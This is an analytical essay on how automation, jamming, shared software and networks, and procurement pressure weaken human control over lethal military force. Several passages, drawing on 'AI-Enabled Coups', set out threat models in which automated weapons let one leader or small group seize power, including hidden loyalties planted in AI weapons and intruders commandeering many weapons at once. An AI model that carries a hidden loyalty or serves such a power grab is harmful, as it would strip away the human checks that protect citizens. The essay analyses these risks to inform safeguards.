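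So far, the software has mainly replaced pilots, while a person still approves the attack. This removes some protection, because each pilot was also watching the target and could object. The operator also has less time for each decision as the group grows. If all the drones reach their targets within two minutes, an operator has 40 seconds per decision with three drones, 15 seconds with eight, and under 5 seconds with 25. An operator could approve the whole group at once, but that only works as a check if the drones are attacking the same target.

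### Testing and approval at the Pentagon

Pressure to buy weapons quickly and cheaply affects human control long before the weapons are used. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, oversees the armed services' testing of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. He called the functions being cut redundant and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

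The services still run their own tests, and the smaller office still reported the problems with the Aegis display in its 2025 review. No public investigation has traced a weapon fault to the cuts. But the cuts came as software was changing more often, which calls for more testing.

AI is likely to increase the number of software changes. New Pentagon software rules, which took effect on September 8, 2026, encourage developers to use AI to work faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the rules also treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write. A human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers remain accountable for the result.

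These are sensible rules, and they show that a push for speed can come with explicit checks. But they work only if reviewers have enough time. If a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour, 2,000 lines changed in a week take ten hours. If AI helps the team produce 20,000 lines in the same week, reading them takes 100 hours, and the program office has to hire reviewers, slow down or accept less careful review. The rules' effect also depends on which functions a program counts as safety-critical, and it could easily leave out software that only recommends targets.

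The guidance on counter-drone weapons puts more direct pressure on reviewers. In a September 28 memo, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo singled out slow safety reviews. It also called for cutting the time to approve software for military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already been tested and validated.

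Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on November 5. Under the guidance, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction mostly concerned which lawyers handle the legal reviews. These reviews continue, but the new text drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel.

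Delay is a risk, since a base without defences may lose aircraft or people to a drone. The memo also has the task force keep a shared store of hazard assessments, which could save reviewers from repeating work and help them spot known problems. But an official who refuses a doubtful system has to report it as a risk, and Vincent describes no matching report for an official who approves one too soon. These weapons will protect bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile ones, so hasty approval could be especially dangerous.

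These policies are too recent for anyone to know their effect on accidents. An older case shows more clearly how saving money can make a system harder to control.

### USS John S. McCain

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died. No weapon was involved, but the crew did not understand a computerised system well enough to correct it in time.

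A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touchscreens. A ProPublica investigation, republished by gCaptain, reported that the new system would save money because fewer sailors would be needed to steer safely. One sailor said the system had many functions he had "no clue" about. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, didn't understand some of the automated functions either, and he got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

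In that mode, crew members at different stations could take over the steering. On the day of the collision, they lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The touchscreens also gave them less physical feedback than mechanical throttles would have. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design made the crew's errors more likely. According to Ding, the modernisation went ahead without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment.

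Cost was only part of the cause. The sailors on the bridge were acutely tired, and the Navy had not trained them enough on the system. These causes are connected, because a ship designed for fewer sailors depends more on each one being rested and well trained. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would bring back physical throttles.

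Saving money on sailors led to large costs later. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the repairs cost more than $200 million and the ship was out of service for over a year. If a sailor costs $100,000 a year, that money would pay for 2,000 sailors for a year.

### The race argument

Even an army that values its safeguards may feel that it can't afford them if its enemy has none. A simple game shows the logic. Two sides each decide whether to keep their checks or remove them. Suppose that being faster than the enemy is worth 2 points, being slower costs 2, and removing checks costs 1 because of the extra mistakes. Side A's result comes first in each cell:

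| | B keeps checks | B removes checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checks** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A removes checks** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A does better by removing its checks whether B keeps its own (+1 instead of 0) or removes them (−1 instead of −2). B is in the same position, so both remove their checks. Neither is faster than the other, and both make more mistakes, so both end up worse off than if they had kept the checks.

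In this game, whatever the other side does, a side that removes its checks gains 2 points from speed and loses 1 to mistakes. If mistakes took away 3 points instead, each side would always do better by keeping its checks. The argument therefore depends on how much mistakes hurt the side that makes them.

In 2003 the US-led coalition lost two jets and three aircrew to its own Patriots, and a Patriot radar to one of its own F-16s. Ding quotes a pilot who was glad the radar was gone: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." An air defence that frightens its own side's pilots reduces that side's combat power even when it doesn't fire.

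This gives armies a selfish reason to keep checks, but they often act on it too late, as with the Patriot's known identification fault. The benefits of speed appear every day, while the harm from a rare mistake is easy to underestimate until it happens. Self-interest also protects friendly troops much better than foreign civilians. An army that shoots down its own jet loses the jet, whereas bombing a school mostly harms the people in it. The race argument is therefore stronger for attacks that endanger foreign civilians.

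The outcome can be better if being faster brings a smaller gain. Suppose it gains a side only half a point, while being slower still loses a side 2 points. A side that removes its checks while the other keeps them then scores −0.5, so each side prefers to keep its checks as long as the other does. But if a side believes the other has removed its checks, it prefers to remove its own. A false rumour that one side has removed its checks could therefore lead both to remove them.

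Another reply is that speed has no value in many decisions. According to Owl Insight, the great majority of Ukraine's long-range drone targets in Russia in November were industrial and economic sites, such as oil refineries. Because a refinery doesn't move, a person can choose it, check recent images and set a narrow area for the attack before launch, even if the drone has no communications link when it arrives. Mobile launchers are harder to check this way because they may leave before a second person has reviewed the target.

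Cheap weapons also cost less to test. Firing 300 drones at $480 each costs $144,000, while firing 300 Patriot interceptors at $4 million each would cost $1.2 billion. Even 30,000 drone flights, enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if none failed, would cost about $14 million, a tiny part of Ukraine's drone budget. The army would have to repeat some tests after each important update, and it would need realistic decoys and mock bystanders, which may cost more than the drones. Thorough testing is therefore possible, but the lack of independent data on the TFL-1 suggests that low cost doesn't guarantee it.

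### Which pressures have the best evidence?

The evidence that outside pressures weaken human control is strongest for jamming. Armies adopted autonomous guidance largely because the links between operators and drones kept failing, and it is cheap and already widely used. It has clearly weakened operators' ability to stop an attack in its last seconds. There is less evidence on how often drones also choose their targets. At short range, connecting the drone to its operator by cable can remove the need for both autonomous guidance and autonomous target selection.

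The calculations of reaction time are equally sound, but they apply mainly to defence against fast missiles and large attacks. They do not justify rushed decisions to strike buildings. In procurement, the USS John S. McCain collision is one well-documented case in which a design meant to save labour contributed to deaths. The procurement policies of 2025 and 2026 changed incentives, but no harm from them has been measured yet.

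The argument that labour costs are weakening control over weapons is the least developed. A person ordering the strike can still manage a group of three to eight drones, at least when they all attack one trench. Routine combat use of 25 drones against separate targets would be much stronger evidence that control is weakening.

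## Can one fault or one intruder affect many weapons at once?

Drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several units fail together because they share a fault, an input or an update. An army can lose many weapons this way, but the result can be worse if the weapons keep working and attack the wrong targets.

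Weapons that run the same program can share its faults, as the Patriot batteries of 1991 shared a clock error. A shared update can also put a new fault into weapons that worked the day before. Weapons with different software can fail together if they take their targets from the same place, since one wrong database entry can misdirect an aircraft, a missile battery and a drone unit. They can also fail together if they need the same network. Ukrainian missions reportedly failed in November 2026 after SpaceX restricted its military satellite service.

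### A thousand drones

Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on a mission, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrongful attack. On average there will be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 wrongful attack per mission, whether or not the drones share their faults. Shared faults do change how far the number of wrongful attacks on a bad mission can exceed that average.

If the faults are independent, the chance of no wrongful attacks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of exactly *k* wrongful attacks is close to 0.37 ÷ *k*!, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. This shrinks very fast as *k* grows, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million.

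Now suppose all the drones share one flaw, and the conditions that trigger it occur in one mission in 1,000. On that mission, every drone attacks wrongly.

| Wrongful attacks in one mission | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 9 | 63% | Never |
| 10 or more | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 | Practically never | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

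The drones with the shared fault look safer nearly all the time. Over 100 missions, they have a 90 percent chance of making no wrongful attacks, while drones with independent faults would make about 100 wrongful attacks. A commander who judged by experience would probably trust the fleet with the shared fault, even though it is more dangerous.

Testers could make the same mistake by counting each drone's flight as a separate trial. If 1,000 drones fly three missions without a failure, that makes 3,000 flights, which by the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. But if the drones share their faults and all face the same conditions on a given mission, the testers have run only three trials, which support only a failure rate below 63 percent at the same confidence.

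Real fleets fall between these extremes. If nine-tenths of each drone's risk is independent and one-tenth is shared, the average is still one wrongful attack, but the chance that all 1,000 drones attack wrongly is 1 in 10,000. If all the faults were independent, even ten wrongful attacks would be about a thousand times less likely than that. A small shared part can therefore account for nearly all the risk of a disaster.

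A shared flaw may not affect every drone at once. If the software mistakes one model of lorry for a rocket launcher, only the drones that encounter one will attack it. A bad update or a wrong target file could affect them all. With a human in the loop, an operator would still have to approve each mistaken attack, which helps if the operators have evidence that does not come from the same software.

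### The networks now being built

In 2019 the Pentagon began trying to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", so that, for example, a Navy radar could supply a target to an Army missile battery. The effort is now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes it as a concept for sharing data across the armed forces and with allies, not a single system. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the original aim as unrealistic and unhelpful.

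The aims are still broad. A requirements document from October 2024 lists 12 functions for the connected systems, including tracking targets across land, sea, air and space, generating and choosing courses of action, and managing authorities such as rules of engagement. An error in managing authorities could loosen the restrictions on many units at once.

GAO criticised the Pentagon for letting the services and regional commands build their own networks largely in isolation. Separate networks are wasteful, but one fault is less likely to affect them all. Officials from several organisations worried that the Pentagon could become dependent on one company's AI software. They were mainly concerned about the cost and difficulty of switching suppliers, but relying on a single supplier would also make shared faults more likely.

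A faulty data source could also influence a growing number of attacks. A targeting team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and officials told GAO that AI tools could raise this to 5,000. If 1 percent of the entries in a shared database were wrong, the team would process about one wrong target every two days at the lower rate and 50 a day at the higher one.

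The Army has gone further towards common software with its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In June 2026 it settled on a common data layer for the network. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril leads the work with its Lattice software, alongside Palantir's Foundry and tools for deploying software. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army wants to extend NGC2 across the force, and that the work is part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Soldiers testing NGC2 in Colorado in 2025 used it in 26 live howitzer missions, though a data layer does not fire anything by itself.

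Less is public about the software that controls drone swarms. Companies such as Swarmer advertise how many drones their software can handle and which decisions the drones make among themselves, but they reveal little about how updates reach the drones or how a drone checks that an order is genuine. Swarmer's usual combat group of three drones limits the harm from one mistaken order, but a software fault could still affect many separate groups, because they can all run the same version.

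### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

There seems to be no public case in which one software fault made a large number of weapons attack at once. The best-documented cases of one fault affecting many systems at once are civilian.

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was filled, but programmers had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

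When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. According to the stock-market regulator's account, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

People had chances to prevent this and to limit it. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up but could not quickly work out where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so they began to produce the same error.

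CrowdStrike sells security software that updates itself over the internet. On July 19, 2024, an update crashed Windows computers by making the software read a 21st item of data when the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had existed since February, but the tests and earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never had to read it. A separate program that checked updates was designed as if all 21 items would be supplied. CrowdStrike had also not tried the update on a small group of customers before sending it to the rest.

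CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

Knight is the closer comparison for wrongful attacks because its software kept acting when it should have stopped. The CrowdStrike failure is more like an air-defence network shutting down, which kills nobody directly but leaves people undefended. In both cases, a shared fault did damage before the people responsible for the system could stop it. Knight's own experts, working on their own servers, took 45 minutes to stop the orders, and many drones would have hit something by then.

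In other respects, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A server can send orders all day, but an attack drone can strike only once and a missile battery runs out of interceptors. Someone also has to move most weapons within range of a target and arm them, and many spend most of their time switched off or disconnected. But the comparison also understates the danger, because both civilian failures were accidents and an enemy would be trying to cause one. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, while nobody can reverse an attack.

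### Many people with access to one command channel

A command channel consists of the people, networks and software that carry an order to use force to a weapon. It is broad if many accounts, contractors and relay stations can send an order or alter one in transit.

Suppose that each account with the power to issue orders has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. With ten accounts, the chance that an intruder gets at least one is about 1 percent a year. With 1,000 accounts, it is 63 percent. The harm then depends on how much each account controls. If it can command only one launcher, the intruder has one launcher, but if it can command every launcher in the region, the intruder may have them all. (How much authority any one commander should have over many weapons is a political question as well as a technical one.)

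Requiring human approval may not stop an intruder who changes the data instead of sending an order. If the intruder relabels a friendly convoy as hostile, any operator who relies on the shared data can approve an attack in good faith. An intruder who can block the communication channel may also block a cease-fire order, unless the order travels by a separate route.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports the main findings of a September 2025 Army memo on the NGC2 prototype. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. The official who wrote the memo concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

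Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that developers had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of a process that helped to find and reduce such weaknesses. These replies are reasonable for a prototype only a few months old, and the Army did find the problems before extending the system across the force. The memo concerned access to data and applications, and the reported findings do not establish that an intruder could have fired a gun. But soldiers were using the prototype in live-fire exercises around the same time, so the Army had connected it to real weapons before settling what each user could see and do.

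### GAO's findings on weapon cybersecurity

The problem is much wider than one network. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined test reports on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could keep a weapon from carrying out its mission. They also took control of systems with fairly simple tools, largely without being detected. Program officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

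GAO also warned that an attacker who gets into one connected system may be able to reach others. An ordinary business system or an old weapon on the same network can therefore put a well-protected new weapon at risk. The agency cautioned that the flaws differed from weapon to weapon and that developers may have fixed them before the weapons entered service. However, it thought the known flaws were probably a small part of the total, since some programs had done no such tests and the tests did not imitate the most capable attackers.

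GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programs than a year earlier had completed cybersecurity assessments before key stages of development. Among the programs meant to deliver within five years, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Both shares are low, but with so few programs, the fall from 25 to 21 percent could easily be chance.

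Most programs also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. More programs than before were applying its principles, and some without a strategy gave the sensible reason that their weapon did not connect to a network.

These figures don't measure how easily someone could break into a weapon, and security may have improved since 2018. But a program that tests late has less time and money to fix the problems it finds. If it connects the weapon to a shared network in the meantime, other weapons may be exposed to the same weakness.

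### The case for shared software and networks

Shared software lets one repair reach every unit. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud strike it was meant to help prevent. With a modern network and a single software version, the Army might have delivered it to every battery within hours.

A single version is also easier to test. If an army runs 30,000 trials of one program and all of them succeed, it has evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it splits those trials among ten different programs, each gets 3,000, and the same perfect results show only that each program's rate is below 1 in 1,000. Using ten programs would limit most faults to a tenth of the weapons, but each program might be less reliable, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that some would share mistakes. One well-tested program is often the better choice for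 avoiding ordinary errors, but it leaves the army more exposed to a rare fault that affects every weapon.

Fast repair also has limits. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround for computers that kept crashing before they could receive the correction. Knight's attempted repair made the problem worse. An update channel that can correct every weapon in an hour can also break them all just as quickly, so its value depends on how carefully the army checks each update before sending it.

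The other main argument for networks is that poor connections between systems have already contributed to deaths. The Patriot crews of 2003 had poor links to other radars, and the Gettysburg's data link had been unreliable for weeks. Better connections might not have changed the result in either case, but they would have given the crews more reason to doubt the label "missile". Despite its warnings, GAO lists battlefield awareness among the benefits of connecting weapons.

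Shared data can also mislead, as the change of track number may have done on the Vincennes. A larger network has more tracks to match and so more chances to mix them up, although better software can make each mix-up less likely.

A networked weapon is most dangerous when many people can give it orders, but much of the benefit comes from letting it receive data. An army can send a battery the position of every friendly aircraft without letting everyone who supplies those positions order it to fire. The crew would still need to know when the data had stopped or become unreliable. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know this about its own identification equipment, and if a shared network failed without warning, every ship in the group could have the same problem.

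## Could automation put the decision to kill in fewer hands?

Limiting who can send orders to a weapon helps to keep intruders out, but it does nothing about an unlawful order from someone entitled to give one. Leaders who gave such orders in the past needed soldiers to carry them out, and the soldiers sometimes refused. The worry about automation has four steps:

1. Using force on a large scale has taken many people.
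2. Some of those people can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or report it.
3. Automated weapons reduce the number of people needed.
4. Whoever holds the command channel therefore faces fewer checks.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. They argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If machines replaced the soldiers, one person might be able to seize power without persuading anyone to help.

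Automation could put the decision to kill in fewer hands in at least four ways. Developers could build weapons that obey one leader even when the orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could give the weapons a hidden loyalty. An intruder could take over many weapons at once. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could secretly build its own force. The first is the most relevant to human control because it requires no secrecy or break-in. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want weapons that obey, and in a crisis the developers may never settle what a weapon should do when the leader and the law conflict.

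Davidson and colleagues base this argument on future AI that surpasses the best human experts and future robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no army is known to have robots that could replace an infantry battalion. A weaker version of the argument, that each person removed from an attack takes away some protection, already applies.

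### How often do soldiers refuse?

Individual conscience is a weak safeguard. In July 1942 a German police battalion shot about 1,500 Jews in one day in Józefów, Poland. When the commander gave the order, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at first. Others dropped out once the killing began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of the men assigned to shoot kept shooting.

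Refusals have been more effective during attempts to seize power. When four French generals took over Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle told their troops by radio not to obey the generals. Many conscripts heard the speech on transistor radios and stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for coup leaders.

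Soldiers can thwart an order just by carrying it out slowly. South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, and the lawmakers managed to meet and vote against the decree. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome to the citizens who resisted and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

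A leader can often replace an officer who refuses an order. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing and later went to prison for it. Other officers took over, and the 38th Group Army played a large part in the killings of June 3 and 4.

A simple calculation shows when numbers help. It assumes that an operation cannot go ahead without every person on a list, and that each decides independently:

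| People whose cooperation is essential | Chance that at least one refuses, if each has a 2% chance of refusing | The same, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If automation cut the list from 100 people to five, the chance that at least one would refuse would fall from 87 percent to 10 percent at the lower rate. Both assumptions are optimistic, though, because most soldiers can be replaced, as Xu was, and a leader can pick a loyal unit and tell everyone in it the same false story.

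Soldiers also watch one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters hurry to make success look inevitable. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. The conscripts in Algeria changed the outcome because they heard a speech and changed their minds together. Singh's account suggests a danger missing from the table, which is that a force of machines would keep following its orders after it became clear that the country was against them.

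One person can report a killing, but the report often comes too late to stop it. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and the villagers they were about to kill, and reported the massacre the same day. The Army still hid it from the public for more than a year. A helicopter without a crew might record such a killing on video, but it would have nobody aboard to be shocked by it.

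### How many people does automation remove?

Software has reduced the number of people needed for some jobs, such as Maven's targeting staff and Swarmer's drone crews, but "unmanned" weapons can still need a lot of people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took 168 people, including mechanics and analysts. Small attack drones need far fewer, but people still have to build, charge, transport and arm them.

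Some of these people are a more useful check on the decision to kill than others. A mechanic who fuels a drone usually doesn't know whom it will attack. The pilot, the analyst who identifies the target and the lawyer who reviews it do know, and software is taking over their jobs. An army could keep 90 percent of its drone staff and still lose most of the people in a position to object.

Besides killing people, plotters who want to seize a country have to occupy ministries, guard prisoners and get officials to come to work. The drones used in Ukraine can destroy a vehicle or kill a person in the street, but they can't do those other jobs. For now, automation would probably help a leader more with assassination or terror than with governing afterwards. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation need not cover the whole military, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when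 the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has roughly 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so a fairly small automated force could matter if everyone else hesitated.

### What nuclear command did about the same problem

Nuclear weapons gave a few people control over enormous force long before drones did, and governments have spent 80 years dealing with the problems this creates. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the central difficulty the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. A measure that helps with one aim often hurts the other.

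Coded locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are mainly meant to prevent unauthorized use. They keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally have. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them installed on US nuclear weapons in Europe, where some of the weapons were on allied aircraft and a thief or a rash officer might have used one. Commanders worried that the locks would cause delays in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had long set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies it.

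The two-person rule guards against a rogue individual. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers in an underground launch centre must turn their keys together. The Minuteman system also guards against both officers in a centre going rogue. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, and by Blair's account, two of the five crews have to send a launch command for the missiles to fly immediately.

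That arrangement is much weaker against a bad order from above. If two crews out of five are enough, then at least four crews must refuse to prevent the launch. If each crew independently had a 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance of four or more refusals would be:

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0067

That is about 1 in 150. Even if each crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, the launch would go ahead about 81 percent of the time. The designers wanted the missiles to work even if the enemy destroyed some of the launch centres, and the same design lets a launch go ahead when some crews refuse.

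The two officers compare codes to confirm that the order is genuine, but this check does not establish whether it is lawful or sane. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later from the service, on the view that launch officers did not need to know this.

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, without the agreement of the defense secretary or Congress. Officers at the Pentagon confirm the president's identity with a code and send the order on. No one who handles it has a formal veto. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and would look for lawful options. Officers have a duty to disobey a clearly illegal order, but they would have minutes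 to decide, and the president could replace a general who objected.

Concentrating the decision in one person creates another weakness, because an enemy could kill that person first. Governments have responded by delegating the decision in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they could not reach him. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few duty officers in a bunker could order full retaliation.

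Autonomous weapons resemble this last case. A commander who activates a weapon that picks its own targets delegates the later decisions in advance, and so does a government that sets Golden Dome to fire by itself in a large attack. A two-person rule at the drone launcher would stop a lone operator from starting a private war, but it would not restrain a president or a general, because the two operators would check only that the order was real. A second person restrains whoever gives the order only if the order cannot take effect without the second person's consent and the person giving it cannot dismiss them on the spot.

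Nuclear command is also a limited guide because it involves far fewer decisions to strike. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so leaders can keep the decision to themselves. Ukraine's drone units strike thousands of targets a day, too many for a head of state to approve.

### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander. US combatant commands, such as Central Command, run military operations, while the armed services recruit, train and equip troops. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command would also have "service-like authorities", so it would do some of both.

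The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, led by Owen West, who is on leave as head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Navy SEAL Max Strasiser. Their November 30 memo sets deadlines of January 7 for sending the president a candidate for commander and October 1, 2027 for initial operation, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A full combatant command needs a new law. If Congress does not pass one, the memo's fallback is for the secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the work could start anyway.

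The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a defence bill that would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the start-up money depends on a different bill that may not pass (Myers (2026), *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Hegseth had earlier planned only a sub-unified command, a smaller headquarters inside an existing one (MeriTalk, *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub-unified command*). US Southern Command set up its own, separate Autonomous Warfare Command in April (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

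Much of the public plan concerns supplying weapons and people:

| Function | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Buying | One command would join buying to operations, but would move decisions and money closer to frontline units |
| Testing | The Senate committee's bill would give its proposed command special testing powers |
| Training and careers | Each military department is to create career fields for robotics |
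| Doctrine | The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare |
| Running operations | Unclear |
| Approving attacks | Nothing specific |

The testing row comes from DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), and most of the other rows come from Vincent's two articles.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces and "deliver persistent combat power". That could mean supplying drones to the regional commands or sending them into battle. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's bet on autonomous warfare* cites internal documents that describe a future command coordinating drone, aircraft and vessel operations in every domain. That coordination might or might not include the authority to fire. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker,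 2026) reports that each service will set up a component of the new command, which is compatible with either supplying drones or sending them into battle.

The nearest precedent for the new command is US Special Operations Command, which trains its own forces and buys some of their equipment, but normally leaves regional commanders to direct those forces once they deploy. If the new command follows that model, it will do little to centralise decisions to attack. If it instead directs drones in every region itself, one headquarters will control an unusually large automated force. Even then, the president and the defense secretary already command all US forces, and a new four-star commander would add a person who could object to their orders. The commander would be a weaker check if the software let the secretary's office send targets straight to the drones.

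The more immediate concern is testing. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the command should overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. A command that does all three will judge its own purchases, and the independent testing office has lost about half its staff. Project Agincourt's leaders intend to measure success by how fast battlefield problems are solved, although they also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

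### The case for obedience to the centre

A military's refusal to fight can also help people who are trying to overthrow a lawful government. When right-wing troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, General Hans von Seeckt declined to send the army against them, reportedly saying that troops do not fire on troops. The elected government had to flee. A general strike and civil servants' refusal to work for the new rulers defeated the coup.

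Civilian control depends on officers obeying elected leaders they may dislike. An automated force that reliably followed lawful orders would be hard for a rebellious general to turn against the government. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse illegal orders, but someone has to decide how it interprets the law in disputed cases. They warn that if the AI deferred to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup.

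Central control can also restrain people on the spot. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot without approval from Moscow. Khrushchev was trying to avoid a war, and a lock on the missiles that only Moscow could open would have helped him. At My Lai, soldiers with rifles killed hundreds of people in a few hours, and headquarters could have stopped them if it had had to release each weapon. Tighter central control would have saved nobody in the massacre at Józefów, because the order came from above.

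Automated weapons could also leave better evidence. A drone can record who gave an order, when, and what the camera showed, whereas soldiers may stay silent out of loyalty to their comrades. Similar records corrected the crew's account of the Vincennes shootdown. But logs help only if they are kept and someone outside the chain of command can read them, so they do little to deter a leader who controls both the weapons and the records. The Army's NGC2 prototype kept no log of its users' actions, and the US has still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

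Another objection is that automation may spread decisions among more people rather than concentrate them. A programmer who sets how sure the software must be before it labels a vehicle hostile influences every later attack, and a junior operator who launches a drone into a map square leaves the choice of target to that programmer's work. Neither has a general's rank, and the danger on this view is that nobody in particular makes the decision to kill.

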